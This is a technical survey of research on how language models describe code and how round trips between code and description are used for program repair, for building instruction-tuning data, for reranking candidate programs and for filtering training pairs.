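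They repeated this with four models on ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes (units that bundle data with the functions that use it). A GPT-4o judge scored the summaries out of 100. Removing the names lowered GPT-4o's score from 87.3 to 58.7 and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7, with the other two models in between. On competition problems, where variables usually have names like `a` and `n` anyway, no model lost more than 5.6 points.

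Part of the drop on ClassEval comes from missing information rather than a failure to understand the code. Without the names, it may be impossible to tell what the code is for, and a description that accurately reports grid updates loses marks for not stating their purpose. The same description might do well in a round trip. But hiding the names also hurt performance when Le and colleagues asked for a program's output on a given input, a task that shouldn't depend on names. First-attempt accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on the competition problems.

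Names in code can mislead models as well as help them. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) asked models to recognize algorithms in code. With random names, the share of algorithms they found fell by 4 to 5 percentage points. They also made fewer false identifications, probably because the name `sort` could no longer lead them to report bubble sort in a method that did something else. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code.

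Misleading comments have a similar effect. Gao and colleagues inserted comments that contradicted the code and asked 16 models to predict its output. Relative to its original level, accuracy fell by an average of 16.0%. GPT-4.1 lost 30.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.5% and GPT-5 lost nothing. Most of the models that reasoned step by step lost little accuracy, though Qwen3-235B lost 27.6%. This suggests that a model describing code is less likely to repeat what a name or comment wrongly implies if it traces the code.

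### What the code does and what it was meant to do

When code has a bug, what it does differs from what it appears meant to do, and a description can match one or the other. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, tested which of the two models describe. They made small changes to working programs, had a model explain the original and changed versions in separate sessions, and checked by hand whether a reader could identify the change from the two explanations.

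In one case that counts as a miss, a function returned the first element of a heap, a data structure that keeps its smallest element at the front. The researchers changed it to return the last element. GPT-4 described both versions as returning the smallest element, which was false for the changed version. In another miss, they removed the value from a return statement, so the function returned nothing. GPT-4's explanations of the two versions weren't false, but they were too vague about the returned value to reveal the change.

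GPT-4's explanations revealed 49.3% of 150 changes to 50 human-written programs, and GPT-5.2's revealed 85.3%. GPT-5.2 was also better at pointing out that a change looked like a bug. Longer and more complicated programs were much harder. On a separate set of programs, GPT-4's rate fell from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for multithreaded programs.

Khatib and colleagues considered regenerating code from the explanations but rejected the idea because the code-writing step could add its own errors or hide a one-character change. In the heap example, for instance, the function is called `get_min`, so a model given that name might return the smallest element even if the explanation correctly said "last".

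Models sometimes rely on what the code does rather than on its apparent purpose. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) asked a model whether test assertions were correct. The model was worse at recognizing correct assertions when the code had a bug, and it justified a wrong verdict by citing what the buggy code returned. The task may explain the difference, since a question about one output directs the model to the lines that produce it, whereas a model can explain a whole function by recognizing a familiar pattern.

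### Repairing code with a round trip

If a model describes what buggy code was meant to do, writing new code from the description may remove the bug. Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues (2025) tried this as a repair method in *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models*. In one example, a Java function compares two lists of numbers, `game` and `guess`, but divides each pair where it should subtract. The model's description refers to the difference between the lists, which is not what the buggy code computes, and the program written from that description works.

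Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues hypothesise that rewriting makes code more typical, which they compare to regression toward the mean. A language model favours probable text, and earlier research found that common patterns in large collections of code are mostly free of bugs, which tend to look unusual. Each half of the round trip should therefore replace some unusual code with something more typical.

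They tested nine models on 423 Java bugs, each confined to one place in the code. Each model wrote a documentation comment for the buggy function, then wrote a new function body from the comment and the function's first line. The prompts didn't mention a bug. The models made several attempts at each bug, ten according to the results section and 25 according to the method description. A bug counted as fixed if any attempt passed all the tests. The table gives the number of bugs fixed.

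| Model | HumanEval-Java (164 bugs) | QuixBugs (40) | Defects4J 1.2 (130) | Defects4J 2.0 (89) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90 | 33 | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84 | 30 | 14 | 2 |
| StarCoderBase (average run) | 36.9 | 19.8 | 9.2 | 6.3 |

The researchers checked GPT-4's 100 fixes on HumanEval-Java by hand and judged 97 correct. GPT-4 fixed only 24 of the 219 bugs in Defects4J, which come from real projects. HumanEval-Java and QuixBugs consist of short, standard exercises with common solutions. A function from a real project may have no common version for the model to reproduce, and the model saw only the function itself.

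Much of the success comes from repeated attempts, with tests used to identify the ones that worked. GPT-3.5 fixed 84 of the HumanEval-Java bugs at temperature 1, but only 39 at temperature 0, where attempts hardly vary. For every model, at least 80% of the failed attempts passed fewer than a tenth of the tests, so without good tests a user would often end up with worse code than the buggy original.

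The results fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. The model could instead recognize the exercise from the function's name and write a fresh solution, relying little on its description. The Java bugs were new, but the Python exercises they were based on had been public since 2021. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues found signs of this kind of memorization when StarCoderBase called a helper function that its description never mentioned. The study didn't measure forward lift, which would separate the two explanations by counting how many bugs disappear when the model sees only the first line and an uninformative comment.

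In another example, a model described the wrong problem but still wrote a correct program. The function `smallest_change` counts how many elements of a list must change for it to read the same in both directions. InCoder, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, interpreted "change" as money and described the problem of paying an amount with the fewest coins. The program it wrote from this description has a variable called `coins` but compares elements from opposite ends of the list. It visits each pair twice, once in each order, and adds one only when the first element is smaller, so it counts each unequal pair once and gives the correct answer.

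Twist and Zhang (2026), in *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, measured this more cleanly, with one attempt per bug at a low temperature. They gave eight models the 164 buggy Python functions of HumanEvalPack, which is also derived from HumanEval. When the prompt asked neutrally for a summary, the program regenerated from that summary was correct for an average of 38% of the bugs. In these cases, either the summary left out the bug or the code-writing step did not reproduce it.

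Asking the models to repair the code directly worked better, at 52% on average. Telling them that the code contained a bug before they summarized it raised the average for summaries to 57%. GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest rate with neutral summaries, 26%, and the highest with bug-aware ones, 65%. It may describe code more faithfully than the other models unless told to look for a mistake, which would make it poor at repairing code by round trip but a good source of documentation.

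The method almost never worked on a model's own mistakes. Twist and Zhang had the same models solve MBPP tasks and sent the failures through a round trip. Neutral summaries fixed about 2% of them, and bug-aware summaries about 5%. The hypothesis predicts this, because a model's own error is already the code it is most likely to write, so rewriting can't make it more typical. Another, simpler reason is that many failures come from misreading the task, and the models no longer had the task description when they attempted the repair.

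### When the unusual code was right

Models' tendency to describe code as more conventional than it is can remove deliberate choices as well as bugs. Microsoft Excel, for example, treats 1900 as a leap year, which it wasn't, to stay compatible with an older spreadsheet program. A model asked to describe such a date function might well write that it follows the usual leap-year rule, and a function regenerated from that description would break the compatibility. The change would count as a success in a repair experiment whose tests assumed the real calendar, but as a failure in a test of self-consistency.

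Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues found that the round trip can also dilute the original coding style, remove comments and reformat the code substantially, which makes it harder to maintain. They recommend the method for small, isolated pieces of code. If the rewritten code became training data, these changes could reduce variety from one generation of models to the next.

Common code isn't always correct. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on completing code where programmers had previously made mistakes. The models produced about as many buggy completions as correct ones, and 44.44% of their bugs were identical to the historical ones. A round trip could therefore replace an unusual but correct line with a common mistake.

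## Making training pairs from existing code

Researchers can pair a program with a model's description of it and train a model to produce one from the other. Such pairs are useful for instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into one that does what a user asks. Each example has an instruction x and a good response y, and training raises log P(y | x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the response given the instruction.

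Good training pairs are expensive when people write both the instruction and the response. *SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta used 10 million human-annotated examples for its Llama 3 models. Code without instructions is plentiful. The Stack, a public collection of permissively licensed code, contains 5 million Python functions with docstrings and far more code without them. But few docstrings read like requests, so a model has to write either new responses to existing instructions or new instructions for existing code.

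### Why generate the instruction

As in back-translation, the output y should be the half that people wrote and tested, which here is the code. The describing model's mistakes then end up in the input description x, which the tuned model reads but doesn't learn to write. If a model writes the code instead, the tuned model learns to imitate any bugs in that code.

This keeps the tuned model from learning to write broken code, but a wrong instruction can still teach it to write the wrong code, because training raises P(y | x) even when the program y doesn't match the instruction x. For example, if the generated instruction for the strict program from task 472 leaves out the ban on repeats, the model learns to add a condition that wasn't requested. If the instruction is to check whether the list is sorted, the model learns to respond with a program that correctly solves a different problem.

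Real output also matters less for code models than it did for translation, because a code model has already trained on an enormous amount of real code before instruction tuning, while a translation system with little training data still has to learn what good German looks like. To test what more real code would add, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Magicoder*, trained CodeLlama-Python-7B on 75,000 functions from open-source projects, with the programmers' own comments as the input. The model's score on HumanEval+ stayed at 34.1%, and its average on six languages other than Python fell from 29.6% to 24.1%. Training on the same number of model-written pairs instead raised the two scores to 55.5% and 37.8%. Wei, Wang and colleagues suspect that many of the comments matched their functions poorly.

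Bugs in the output do less damage than the argument suggests. Wei, Cassano and colleagues trained the base model CodeQwen1.5-7B only on programs that had failed their tests, and its HumanEval+ score still rose from 45.7% to 57.9%. Training on the same number of passing programs raised it to 65.2%. A model wrote both the programs and the tests, so some of the failing programs may have been correct. Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeInstruct*, found a smaller gap with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. It scored 75.3% after training on 500,000 answers that failed every test and 78.4% after training on 500,000 that passed. Much of the benefit of instruction tuning must come from something other than correct code, perhaps from learning to respond to a request at all.

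### One program in four kinds of pair

Methods that start from existing code differ in whether they use that code as the output. The table shows what each method might do with the strict program. The instructions are invented for illustration, as is the repair in the last row, where a programmer adds the missing length condition to the lenient program.

| Method | What the model takes from the code | Instruction (input) | Response (output) |
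|---|---|---|---|
| Description (Inverse-Instruct) | what the program does | Check whether a list is a run of consecutive integers without repeats. | the strict program itself |
| Inspiration (OSS-Instruct) | an idea from a few lines, such as the comparison of two sets | Given the ticket numbers sold today, list the missing ones. | a new program |
| Concepts (SelfCodeAlign) | labels such as "set comparison" and "input validation" | Write a class that records free seats in a row and finds the longest free block. | a new program that passes the model's own tests |
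| Commit to issue (R2E-Gym) | a change to the code and a test that it fixed | The function returns True for [1, 2, 2, 3] but should return False. | the steps of a coding agent that fixed the bug |

Only the description method keeps the original program as the output. Researchers don't always make this distinction. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites Magicoder as a precedent for back-translation, but the model that generated Magicoder's data wrote both a new problem and a new solution, so the instruction doesn't describe the original code.

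### Describing the code: Inverse-Instruct

*InverseCoder* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tunes a model on a public set of about 110,000 instruction-answer pairs. Its method, Inverse-Instruct, then has this model write a second instruction for each program, since one program can answer many different requests.

1. Extract the code. Keep answers that contain a marked block of code or that pass a syntax check, and delete the surrounding text. If there are several blocks, keep the first, because the others are usually tests or usage examples.
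2. Describe it. The tuned model writes ten instructions for each program, from prompts with varied openings.
3. Choose one. The same model reads each instruction together with the code and judges whether the code is a correct answer. The instruction with the highest score wins.

The score in the third step is

score = exp(z_YES) / (exp(z_YES) + exp(z_NO))

where z_YES and z_NO are the raw values that the model gives to "YES" and "NO" as the first word of its verdict. This uses the model's degree of confidence, which a plain yes or no would hide. The result is 90,363 new pairs. Wu and colleagues train the base model on these first and then on the original pairs.

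Inverse-Instruct has a small model describe programs that GPT-4 wrote for the original set. The code in these pairs is "real" only in the sense that the describing model didn't write it.

Wu and colleagues chose to generate instructions because they found that tuned models describe code better than they write it. They tested two models with about 7 billion parameters on MBPP Plus (MBPP+). The models solved 62.4% and 70.2% of the tasks when they wrote code from the human descriptions. The models then described the reference solutions, and GPT-4 wrote programs from those descriptions, of which 74.3% and 79.0% were correct. When people instead wrote the programs for 30 of the tasks, 86.7% and 80.0% were correct.

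This comparison favours describing code over writing it, because a model that describes code starts with a correct solution, whereas a model that writes code has to find one. GPT-4, which is much better at programming, then turned the descriptions back into code. As in other round trips, it could also have filled gaps in a description or followed one that went through the code line by line. Still, about three-quarters of the descriptions or more were good enough for a capable model to work from, and that matters far more for training pairs than elegance does.

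Changing one part of the method at a time is a better test, and Wu and colleagues did this with CodeLlama-Python-7B. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Training data | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 68.9 | 59.3 |
| Model writes new code for the old instructions | 67.1 | 60.1 |
| Model writes one new instruction per program, with no selection | 71.3 | 58.2 |
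| Best of ten new instructions (Inverse-Instruct) | 72.0 | 60.1 |
| Best three of ten | 67.1 | 58.5 |
| Best five of ten | 65.2 | 53.4 |
| New instructions, answered with the model's own code | 68.9 | 57.7 |

Generating instructions beat generating code by 4.9 points on HumanEval+ and tied with it on MBPP+. The gain disappeared when the model wrote its own code for the new instructions. This supports keeping the existing program as the output and suggests that much of the benefit comes from GPT-4's code.

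The rows with three and five instructions per program are the best evidence that wrong instructions do harm. The output programs are the same, but the model ranked the extra instructions lower, and with five instructions per program the scores fall below those of a model trained without the new data. Repetition may also contribute, since each program then appears five times in the new data.

Differences of a few points in this table could easily be noise. In a separate comparison, Wu and colleagues picked one of the ten instructions at random, which is almost the same procedure as writing a single instruction without selection, yet it scored 3.0 points lower on HumanEval+, at 68.3%. The gain from Inverse-Instruct on this model is 3.1 points, or five problems. The effect is probably real but small. The stronger evidence for it is that all three models they tried improved on both benchmarks,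 by 3.1 to 3.7 points on HumanEval+ and 0.8 to 1.5 on MBPP+. On a set of 1,000 data-science problems, two of the models improved and one got slightly worse.

### Borrowing an idea: OSS-Instruct

Magicoder's method, OSS-Instruct, uses existing code only to make the generated problems more varied. Earlier projects gave a model a few examples and asked it for new problems; Code Alpaca produced 20,000 instructions from 21 seed tasks this way. Wei, Wang and colleagues argue that such data inherits the biases of the model and the seeds. They instead took one snippet of 1 to 15 lines from each of 80,000 files, half of them in Python. For each snippet, GPT-3.5 wrote a problem inspired by it and then a solution. About 75,000 pairs remained after cleaning, which included removing benchmark problems.

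Some snippets are so short that they hardly compute anything by themselves. GPT-3.5 couldn't have described what they compute, but it could still devise tasks from them. Given one line of shell script that runs a program called `makeErrorFile.py`, it devised a task about producing an error file from a dataset. Given a few import statements, including one for a library that simulates electric motors, it devised a task about training an agent to control a motor.

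The case for real output doesn't apply here, because GPT-3.5 wrote the solutions. Wei, Wang and colleagues deliberately kept noisy solutions, including incomplete programs, because they believed a model could still learn from them. The original code can help only by influencing the choice of problem or by serving as context while GPT-3.5 writes the solution.

### Extracting concepts: SelfCodeAlign

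For SelfCodeAlign, Wei, Cassano and colleagues filtered the 5 million Python functions down to 250,000 with good documentation and consistent data types. They added a step between the code and the task, in which a base model listed the programming concepts in each function, such as pattern matching or data type conversion. The model then wrote a new task from those concepts, with a randomly chosen difficulty and format (a function, a class or a whole program). It also wrote several answers to the task, each with its own tests. The researchers ran the tests and kept one passing answer at random. CodeQwen1.5-7B made 74,000 pairs this way for its own training, guided by 21 worked examples in the prompts.

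Extracting concepts from the code before writing a task improved the results. In a smaller experiment, the tuned model scored 65.2% on HumanEval+ with this step and 59.8% when the base model wrote the task directly from the function. The researchers think a prompt containing a raw function looks unlike anything in the base model's training data and distracts it. Replacing the carefully filtered functions with random snippets lowered the score by only 1.2 points, so the quality of the original code hardly mattered once the model had reduced it to a list of concepts.

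The tests can't catch a misunderstanding that the model makes in both the program and its tests. Wei, Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that the generated tests may be wrong. SelfCodeAlign doesn't use a different kind of filter, which checks an instruction by regenerating its code.

### Larger datasets

Ahmad and colleagues scaled these methods up to 5 million Python tasks. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to write a task inspired by each of 1.43 million real functions. They discarded the solutions and used the tasks as seeds, along with 25,443 programming-contest questions. A model then made new tasks by altering one seed or drawing on several. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote the final answers, so a finished pair is at least two steps removed from any human-written function.

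The extra steps seem to help. Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.2% on HumanEval+ after training on 4 million of these pairs, compared with 63.4% after training on 4 million pairs made by OSS-Instruct alone. But to get 4 million pairs from OSS-Instruct alone, Ahmad and colleagues had to run it three times over the same functions, which probably made its tasks more repetitive.

*Infinite-Instruct* (Xing, Lu and colleagues, 2025) has two halves, and the first, called "Reverse Construction", turns code into problems. The prompt forbids using the snippet as the answer, so the snippet again only inspires the problem, and this isn't back-translation despite the name. GPT-3.5 wrote the snippets, which come from Magicoder's dataset. In the second half, GPT-4o links keywords from the generated problems and from programming tutorials in a graph of related concepts, and writes more problems from the linked groups.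 GPT-4o answers all the problems, and tools that check code for errors without running it discard about a tenth of the answers.

### How much comes from a stronger teacher

If a stronger model writes the answers, the student model may improve just by imitating it. The table shows who wrote each half of the data and how the scores changed. The starting scores aren't comparable because they come from models with different tuning. For Magicoder and SelfCodeAlign, they come from the untuned base model, and for InverseCoder, from the same model tuned on GPT-4's pairs alone. For OpenCodeInstruct, they come from Meta's own tuned version, and for Infinite-Instruct, from the same base model tuned on Magicoder's pairs.

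| Dataset | New pairs | Who wrote the instructions | Who wrote the code | Trained model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InverseCoder | 90,000 | the model being improved | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 73.2 → 76.8 | 67.5 → 69.0 |
| Magicoder | 75,000 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | CodeLlama-Python-7B | 34.1 → 55.5 | 45.4 → 52.6 |
| Magicoder, weaker teacher | 20,000 | Mixtral-8x7B | Mixtral-8x7B | CodeLlama-Python-7B | 34.1 → 55.5 | 45.4 → 50.4 |
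| SelfCodeAlign | 74,000 | the base model itself | the base model itself | CodeQwen1.5-7B | 45.7 → 67.1 | 60.2 → 65.2 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | 5 million | Qwen2.5-32B (seed tasks) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 → 73.2 | 60.6 → 66.4 |
| Infinite-Instruct | 180,000 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | – | 70.6 → 73.8 |

Most of InverseCoder's improvement over its base model came from training pairs written by GPT-4. The untuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored 39.6% on HumanEval+. Training on GPT-4's pairs added 33.6 points, and training on instructions the model itself wrote for GPT-4's code added another 3.6.

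SelfCodeAlign gained 21.4 points on HumanEval+ without a teacher model. Magicoder gained the same amount with GPT-3.5 as its teacher, but the base models differ, so the match is a coincidence. Still, a gain this large without a teacher means that tuning can bring out abilities a base model already has. The gain was much smaller on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, where Wei, Cassano and colleagues report a rise from 21.8% to 23.4%.

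The experiment with Mixtral supports the same conclusion. Mixtral scored 39.6% on HumanEval+, and the student trained on its data scored 55.5%, the same as the student trained on almost four times as much data from GPT-3.5. Copying alone can't explain why the student scored almost 16 points higher than Mixtral.

Wei, Cassano and colleagues also had five models of different strengths each make a dataset, then trained models on one another's data. Models scored 1.3 to 3.7 points higher on HumanEval+ when trained on their own data than on data from the next stronger model. But the weakest model, StarCoder2-3B, did better with data from a much stronger model, scoring 42.1% with data from DeepSeek-Coder-33B and 35.4% with its own.

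Their claim to beat GPT-4o is weaker. CodeQwen1.5-7B scored 67.1% after training on its own answers and 65.9% after training on GPT-4o's answers to the same instructions, a difference of two problems. Only its own answers had gone through the test filter, which added 3.6 points in the smaller experiment. With the same filter, GPT-4o's answers might well have led to a higher score.

For Infinite-Instruct, Xing and colleagues report average improvements over training on Magicoder's original data of up to 21.70% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 36.95% for a 32-billion-parameter one. As a control, they also had GPT-4o write new answers to Magicoder's old problems, which separates the effect of the answers from that of the problems. Compared with training on those answers, the improvements from the same two versions of Infinite-Instruct are only 11.92% and 2.59%. The larger model's plain average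 on the six coding benchmarks was 59.8 with GPT-3.5's answers to the old problems, 66.4 with GPT-4o's answers to them, and between 66.2 and 66.9 with the new problems, depending on the version. Nearly all of its gain in coding therefore came from using GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5 to write the answers. The smaller model did benefit from the new data, rising from 55.8 to 58.3, though it also trained on more than twice as many examples.

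### From commits to issue descriptions

Newer work trains coding agents, models that search a project's files, edit them and run its tests over many steps. An agent's instruction is usually an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request. Most projects have far more commits (recorded changes to the code) than issues that explain them, so researchers have models write the missing issues.

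Jain and colleagues first had a model describe the change, but found the results too generic. They noticed that human bug reports often include a failing test or an error message, so they looked for tests that fail before a commit and pass after it, and generated such tests where a commit had none. They then gave the model the commit message, the change and the test results from before and after, and told it to describe a failing input and the behaviour a user would expect, without revealing the solution. This produced 8,135 tasks, over 2.5 times as many as the human-written issues would have allowed.

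Keeping the solution out of the issue is difficult, as one of the paper's examples shows. In an image library, the code that makes thumbnails called `load()` before `draft()`, when it should have called `draft()` first. The generated issue states this in its title. A user would have noticed only that thumbnails were slow to make or came out wrong, and the agent was supposed to find the cause.

R2E-Gym trains on a model's solutions instead of the programmer's fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the tasks, and 3,321 attempts that passed the tests were kept. After training on these, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B went from 7.0% to 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues. Because the existing code is now used to check the output, a bad instruction has a different effect. If the issue describes the wrong bug, Claude will probably fail the tests, and the attempt will be left out of the training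 data. An issue that leaks the fix is more harmful because the attempt passes, and Qwen learns to carry out a repair that somebody has already worked out.

Generated issues appear to work about as well as real ones for training. A model trained on 400 successful attempts at real issues scored 28.0%, and one trained on 400 successful attempts at generated issues and tests scored 27.8%. The skill in the training examples still comes from Claude in both cases.

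In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the largest of the later datasets, with 100,000 tasks drawn from 6 million pull requests (proposed changes that programmers submit for review). They advise against using a pull request's own description as the instruction, because programmers often write it after the fix and mention the solution. Instead, Gemini 3 Pro writes the task after reading both the change and the tests. It needs the tests because they may call functions that don't exist yet, whose names an agent can't guess. DeepSeek-V3.2 then supplied 71,498 worked examples. Training on them raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22% to 64% according to the paper's abstract, or 60% according to its introduction. Here too a stronger model wrote the outputs, and without a comparison with self-generated attempts, we can't tell how much that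 contributed.

Pipelines still differ in how they get their instructions. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that takes the problem statement straight from the commit and reduces about 236,000 commits to between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks. It keeps a task only if the tests pass with the programmer's change and fail without it. This check ensures that the tests are meaningful, but the instruction may still be unclear. In the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), a model writes the instructions from the change, the linked issue and the surrounding code. *SWE-Next* (2026) bases its instructions on summaries of the change and evidence from failing tests.

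Other projects plant new bugs in working code, so they don't depend on the supply of past fixes. *SWE-smith* (2025) had a model modify the code of a single version of the Flask web framework, which produced 267 bugs. Its issue generator doesn't check for missing details or leaked solutions, and the paper advises against using the tasks for evaluation as they stand.

*SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to plant more realistic bugs by reversing 13,407 real fixes. Qwen3.5-9B is given the repaired file and learns to output the change that breaks it. In a second version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash describes each reversed change in words, and Qwen3.5-9B learns to write such descriptions for new files. Another model then carries them out as ordinary editing instructions, without being told that the result will be a bug. If a test that used to pass now fails, a model writes an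 issue from the change, the test and its output.

This restores the original advantage of starting from existing code, because the code before the damage is always available as a correct solution. Three software engineers compared the second version's bugs with real bugs from the same code, and 61.2% of the time they judged the generated bug more likely to occur in practice. The real bugs had actually occurred, so a figure above 50% probably means that the generated ones look more typical.

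The tasks are also hard. Four recent models solved 17% to 37% of them, compared with 70% to 97% of SWE-bench Verified. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the bugs, but vague issues would lower scores too. Their automatic check shows that the planted bug breaks a test, but not whether the issue gives an agent enough information to fix it.

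## Using the round trip to filter data or reward a model

A round trip checks whether a description contains enough information to write the program, because a model has to rebuild the program from it. Running the program's tests can only show that the program works. Researchers use the round-trip result to rank programs that a model has already written, to filter the pairs that a later model will learn from, and to train a model to score well. Each use selects more strongly for high scores than the one before, which makes it more likely to favour outputs that score well for the wrong reason.

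### Ranking candidate programs

A model that writes many programs for one task often gets some of them right, but picking a correct one requires a way to rank them. The simplest way is to pick the program c with the highest P(c | d), the probability that the model assigns to the program given the task description d. The reverse method ranks programs by P(d | c), the probability of the original description given the program. This is only half a round trip, since the model scores the original description instead of writing a new one.

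Chen and colleagues tried this with Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model. They trained a version of it to write docstrings from code and graded 20.3% of its docstrings as correct. Choosing programs by the probability this version gave the original docstring worked better than choosing at random but worse than choosing by the program's average log-probability, and it appeared to overfit quickly. Since this version usually described code incorrectly, its probabilities may have been a poor measure of whether a docstring fit a program.

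Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, combined both directions. They used one model with two prompts and added the logarithms:

score(c) = log P(c | d) + log P(d | c)

The second term helps because of Bayes' rule, P(d | c) = P(c | d) · P(d) / P(c). P(d) is the same for every candidate, so ranking by the reverse probability is the same as ranking by the forward probability divided by P(c), which is how common the program is in general. A function body that contains only `return` is fairly probable for any task, so forward ranking tends to favour it. Dividing by P(c) removes that advantage.

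The table gives the percentage of tasks solved when Codex chose one program out of 25. For the rows marked "per token", Zhang and colleagues divided each log-probability by the length of the text, which offsets the preference for short programs.

| Method of choosing | HumanEval | MBPP (cleaned version) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 49.2 | 58.8 |
| Forward, P(c \| d) | 45.1 | 59.8 |
| Reverse, P(d \| c) | 61.2 | 59.5 |
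| Both | 56.7 | 64.4 |
| Forward, per token | 60.2 | 60.5 |
| Both, per token | 62.5 | 61.6 |

On HumanEval, choosing by the forward probability was worse than choosing at random. Correcting for length fixed most of this problem, and also using the reverse direction then added only 2.3 points. Across eight models and six datasets, the better of the two combined scores beat the better of the two forward scores in 43 of 48 cases, though the size of the gain varied widely.

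Zhang and colleagues also planted bad programs among the candidates to see which scores would favour them. Ranking by P(d | c) alone tended to favour a function whose body was just a comment repeating the task description, because the comment made the description very easy to predict even though the program did nothing. They therefore stripped comments and standardized function names before ranking, and removed empty and repetitive programs. Without these steps, accuracy for the reverse direction on HumanEval fell from 61.2% to 57.7%.

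*Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation* (Cao, Apel and colleagues, 2025) retested the combined score on four newer open models and three benchmarks, with ten candidates per task. The combined score beat the forward score in nine of the twelve model-benchmark pairs, usually by one to four points, tied in one and lost in two. The larger loss was with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder on MBPP+, where accuracy fell from 77.6% to 69.6%.

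Their own method, CodeRSA, has the model describe every candidate, and then compares the candidates in pairs. Let d₀ be the original task, and d₁ and d₂ the model's descriptions of programs c₁ and c₂. The first program wins if this margin is positive:

Δ = [log P(c₁ | d₀) − log P(c₁ | d₂)] − [log P(c₂ | d₀) − log P(c₂ | d₁)]

Suppose c₁ is the strict program from task 472 and c₂ is the lenient one, whose description doesn't forbid repeats. If the task forbids repeats, c₁ should be more probable given the task than given c₂'s description, and c₂ should be less probable, so c₁ wins. A program's final score combines its share of wins with its average log-probability across all the descriptions.

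CodeRSA beat the combined score in all twelve settings. With Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval+, it solved 59.9% of tasks, compared with 52.0% for the combined score and 49.5% for a random choice. At least one of the ten programs was correct for 81.9% of tasks, so CodeRSA achieved about a third of the possible improvement over a random choice. In a timing test, it took 3.16 seconds per task, compared with 0.42 for the combined score.

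### Filtering training pairs

Meta used a complete round trip to make training data for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the procedure, which Meta used for skills such as documentation and explanation, where running code doesn't reveal much about quality. It starts from code snippets in the data that Llama 3 had already trained on:

1. Llama 3 documents or explains a snippet.
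2. It writes new code from the documentation or explanation alone.
3. It compares the new code with the original and rates how faithful it is. Meta keeps the examples with the highest ratings.

This produced about 1.2 million dialogues on explaining, writing, documenting and debugging code. In the documentation dialogues, the model-written text is the output, so the tuned model learns to write text like it, including any mistakes. Filtering therefore matters more here than in Inverse-Instruct, where the model only checks that existing code answers an instruction it has written. But Llama 3 describes the code, writes new code from the description and judges the result, so a misunderstanding that affects all three steps can get through the filter.

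The benefit of any such filter depends on how often it accepts good and bad pairs. Let g be the share of pairs that are good, a the share of good pairs that pass, and b the share of bad pairs that pass. Then

share of good pairs after filtering = g · a / (g · a + (1 − g) · b)

Suppose 600 of 1,000 pairs are good, and the filter accepts 80% of good pairs and 20% of bad ones. It keeps 480 good pairs and 80 bad ones, so the share of good pairs rises from 60% to about 86%. It also discards 120 good pairs.

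Those 120 will tend to be pairs with difficult code, because a correct description of difficult code is more likely to fail a round trip than one of easy code. Suppose 400 of the good pairs are easy and pass 95% of the time, while 200 are hard and pass 50% of the time. The filter still accepts 80% of the good pairs, but 100 of the 120 it discards are hard. Hard pairs fall from a third of the good pairs to about a fifth of those kept.

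Meta had this problem with a different filter, which used earlier versions of Llama 3 to rate other coding examples for correctness and style. Keeping only examples with perfect ratings lowered benchmark scores, mainly because it removed too many challenging prompts. Meta reversed the drop by revising answers to the hardest prompts until they passed the filter.

Repeated attempts also weaken a filter. Suppose a model cannot describe a certain function correctly, but each wrong description independently has a 20% chance of passing. If the model writes ten descriptions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

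*QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), a paper on generating Verilog circuit designs, gives a theorem that if a round trip is certain to preserve meaning, both of its steps preserve meaning. The theorem relies on an assumption called NL-Code Deterministic Equivalence, which has to rule out private conventions, in which a model misuses a phrase and misreads it in the same way. The theorem also requires certainty, which a few successful samples don't establish. The researchers selected about 3,100 examples for reinforcement learning.

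### Checking three versions against one another

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2023) reduced this dependence on a model's judgement by adding formal annotations to each example's code and docstring. The annotations state precisely what the function requires and guarantees. The programs are in Dafny, a language whose verifier can prove that code satisfies its annotations. This proof is one of six checks that an example must pass, and GPT-4 does the writing in the other five.

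| Start from | Check against | How the check works |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Annotations | Dafny proves that the code satisfies them |
| Annotations | Code | GPT-4 writes new code, and a test compares its outputs with the original's |
| Docstring | Code | GPT-4 writes new code, and a test compares its outputs with the original's |
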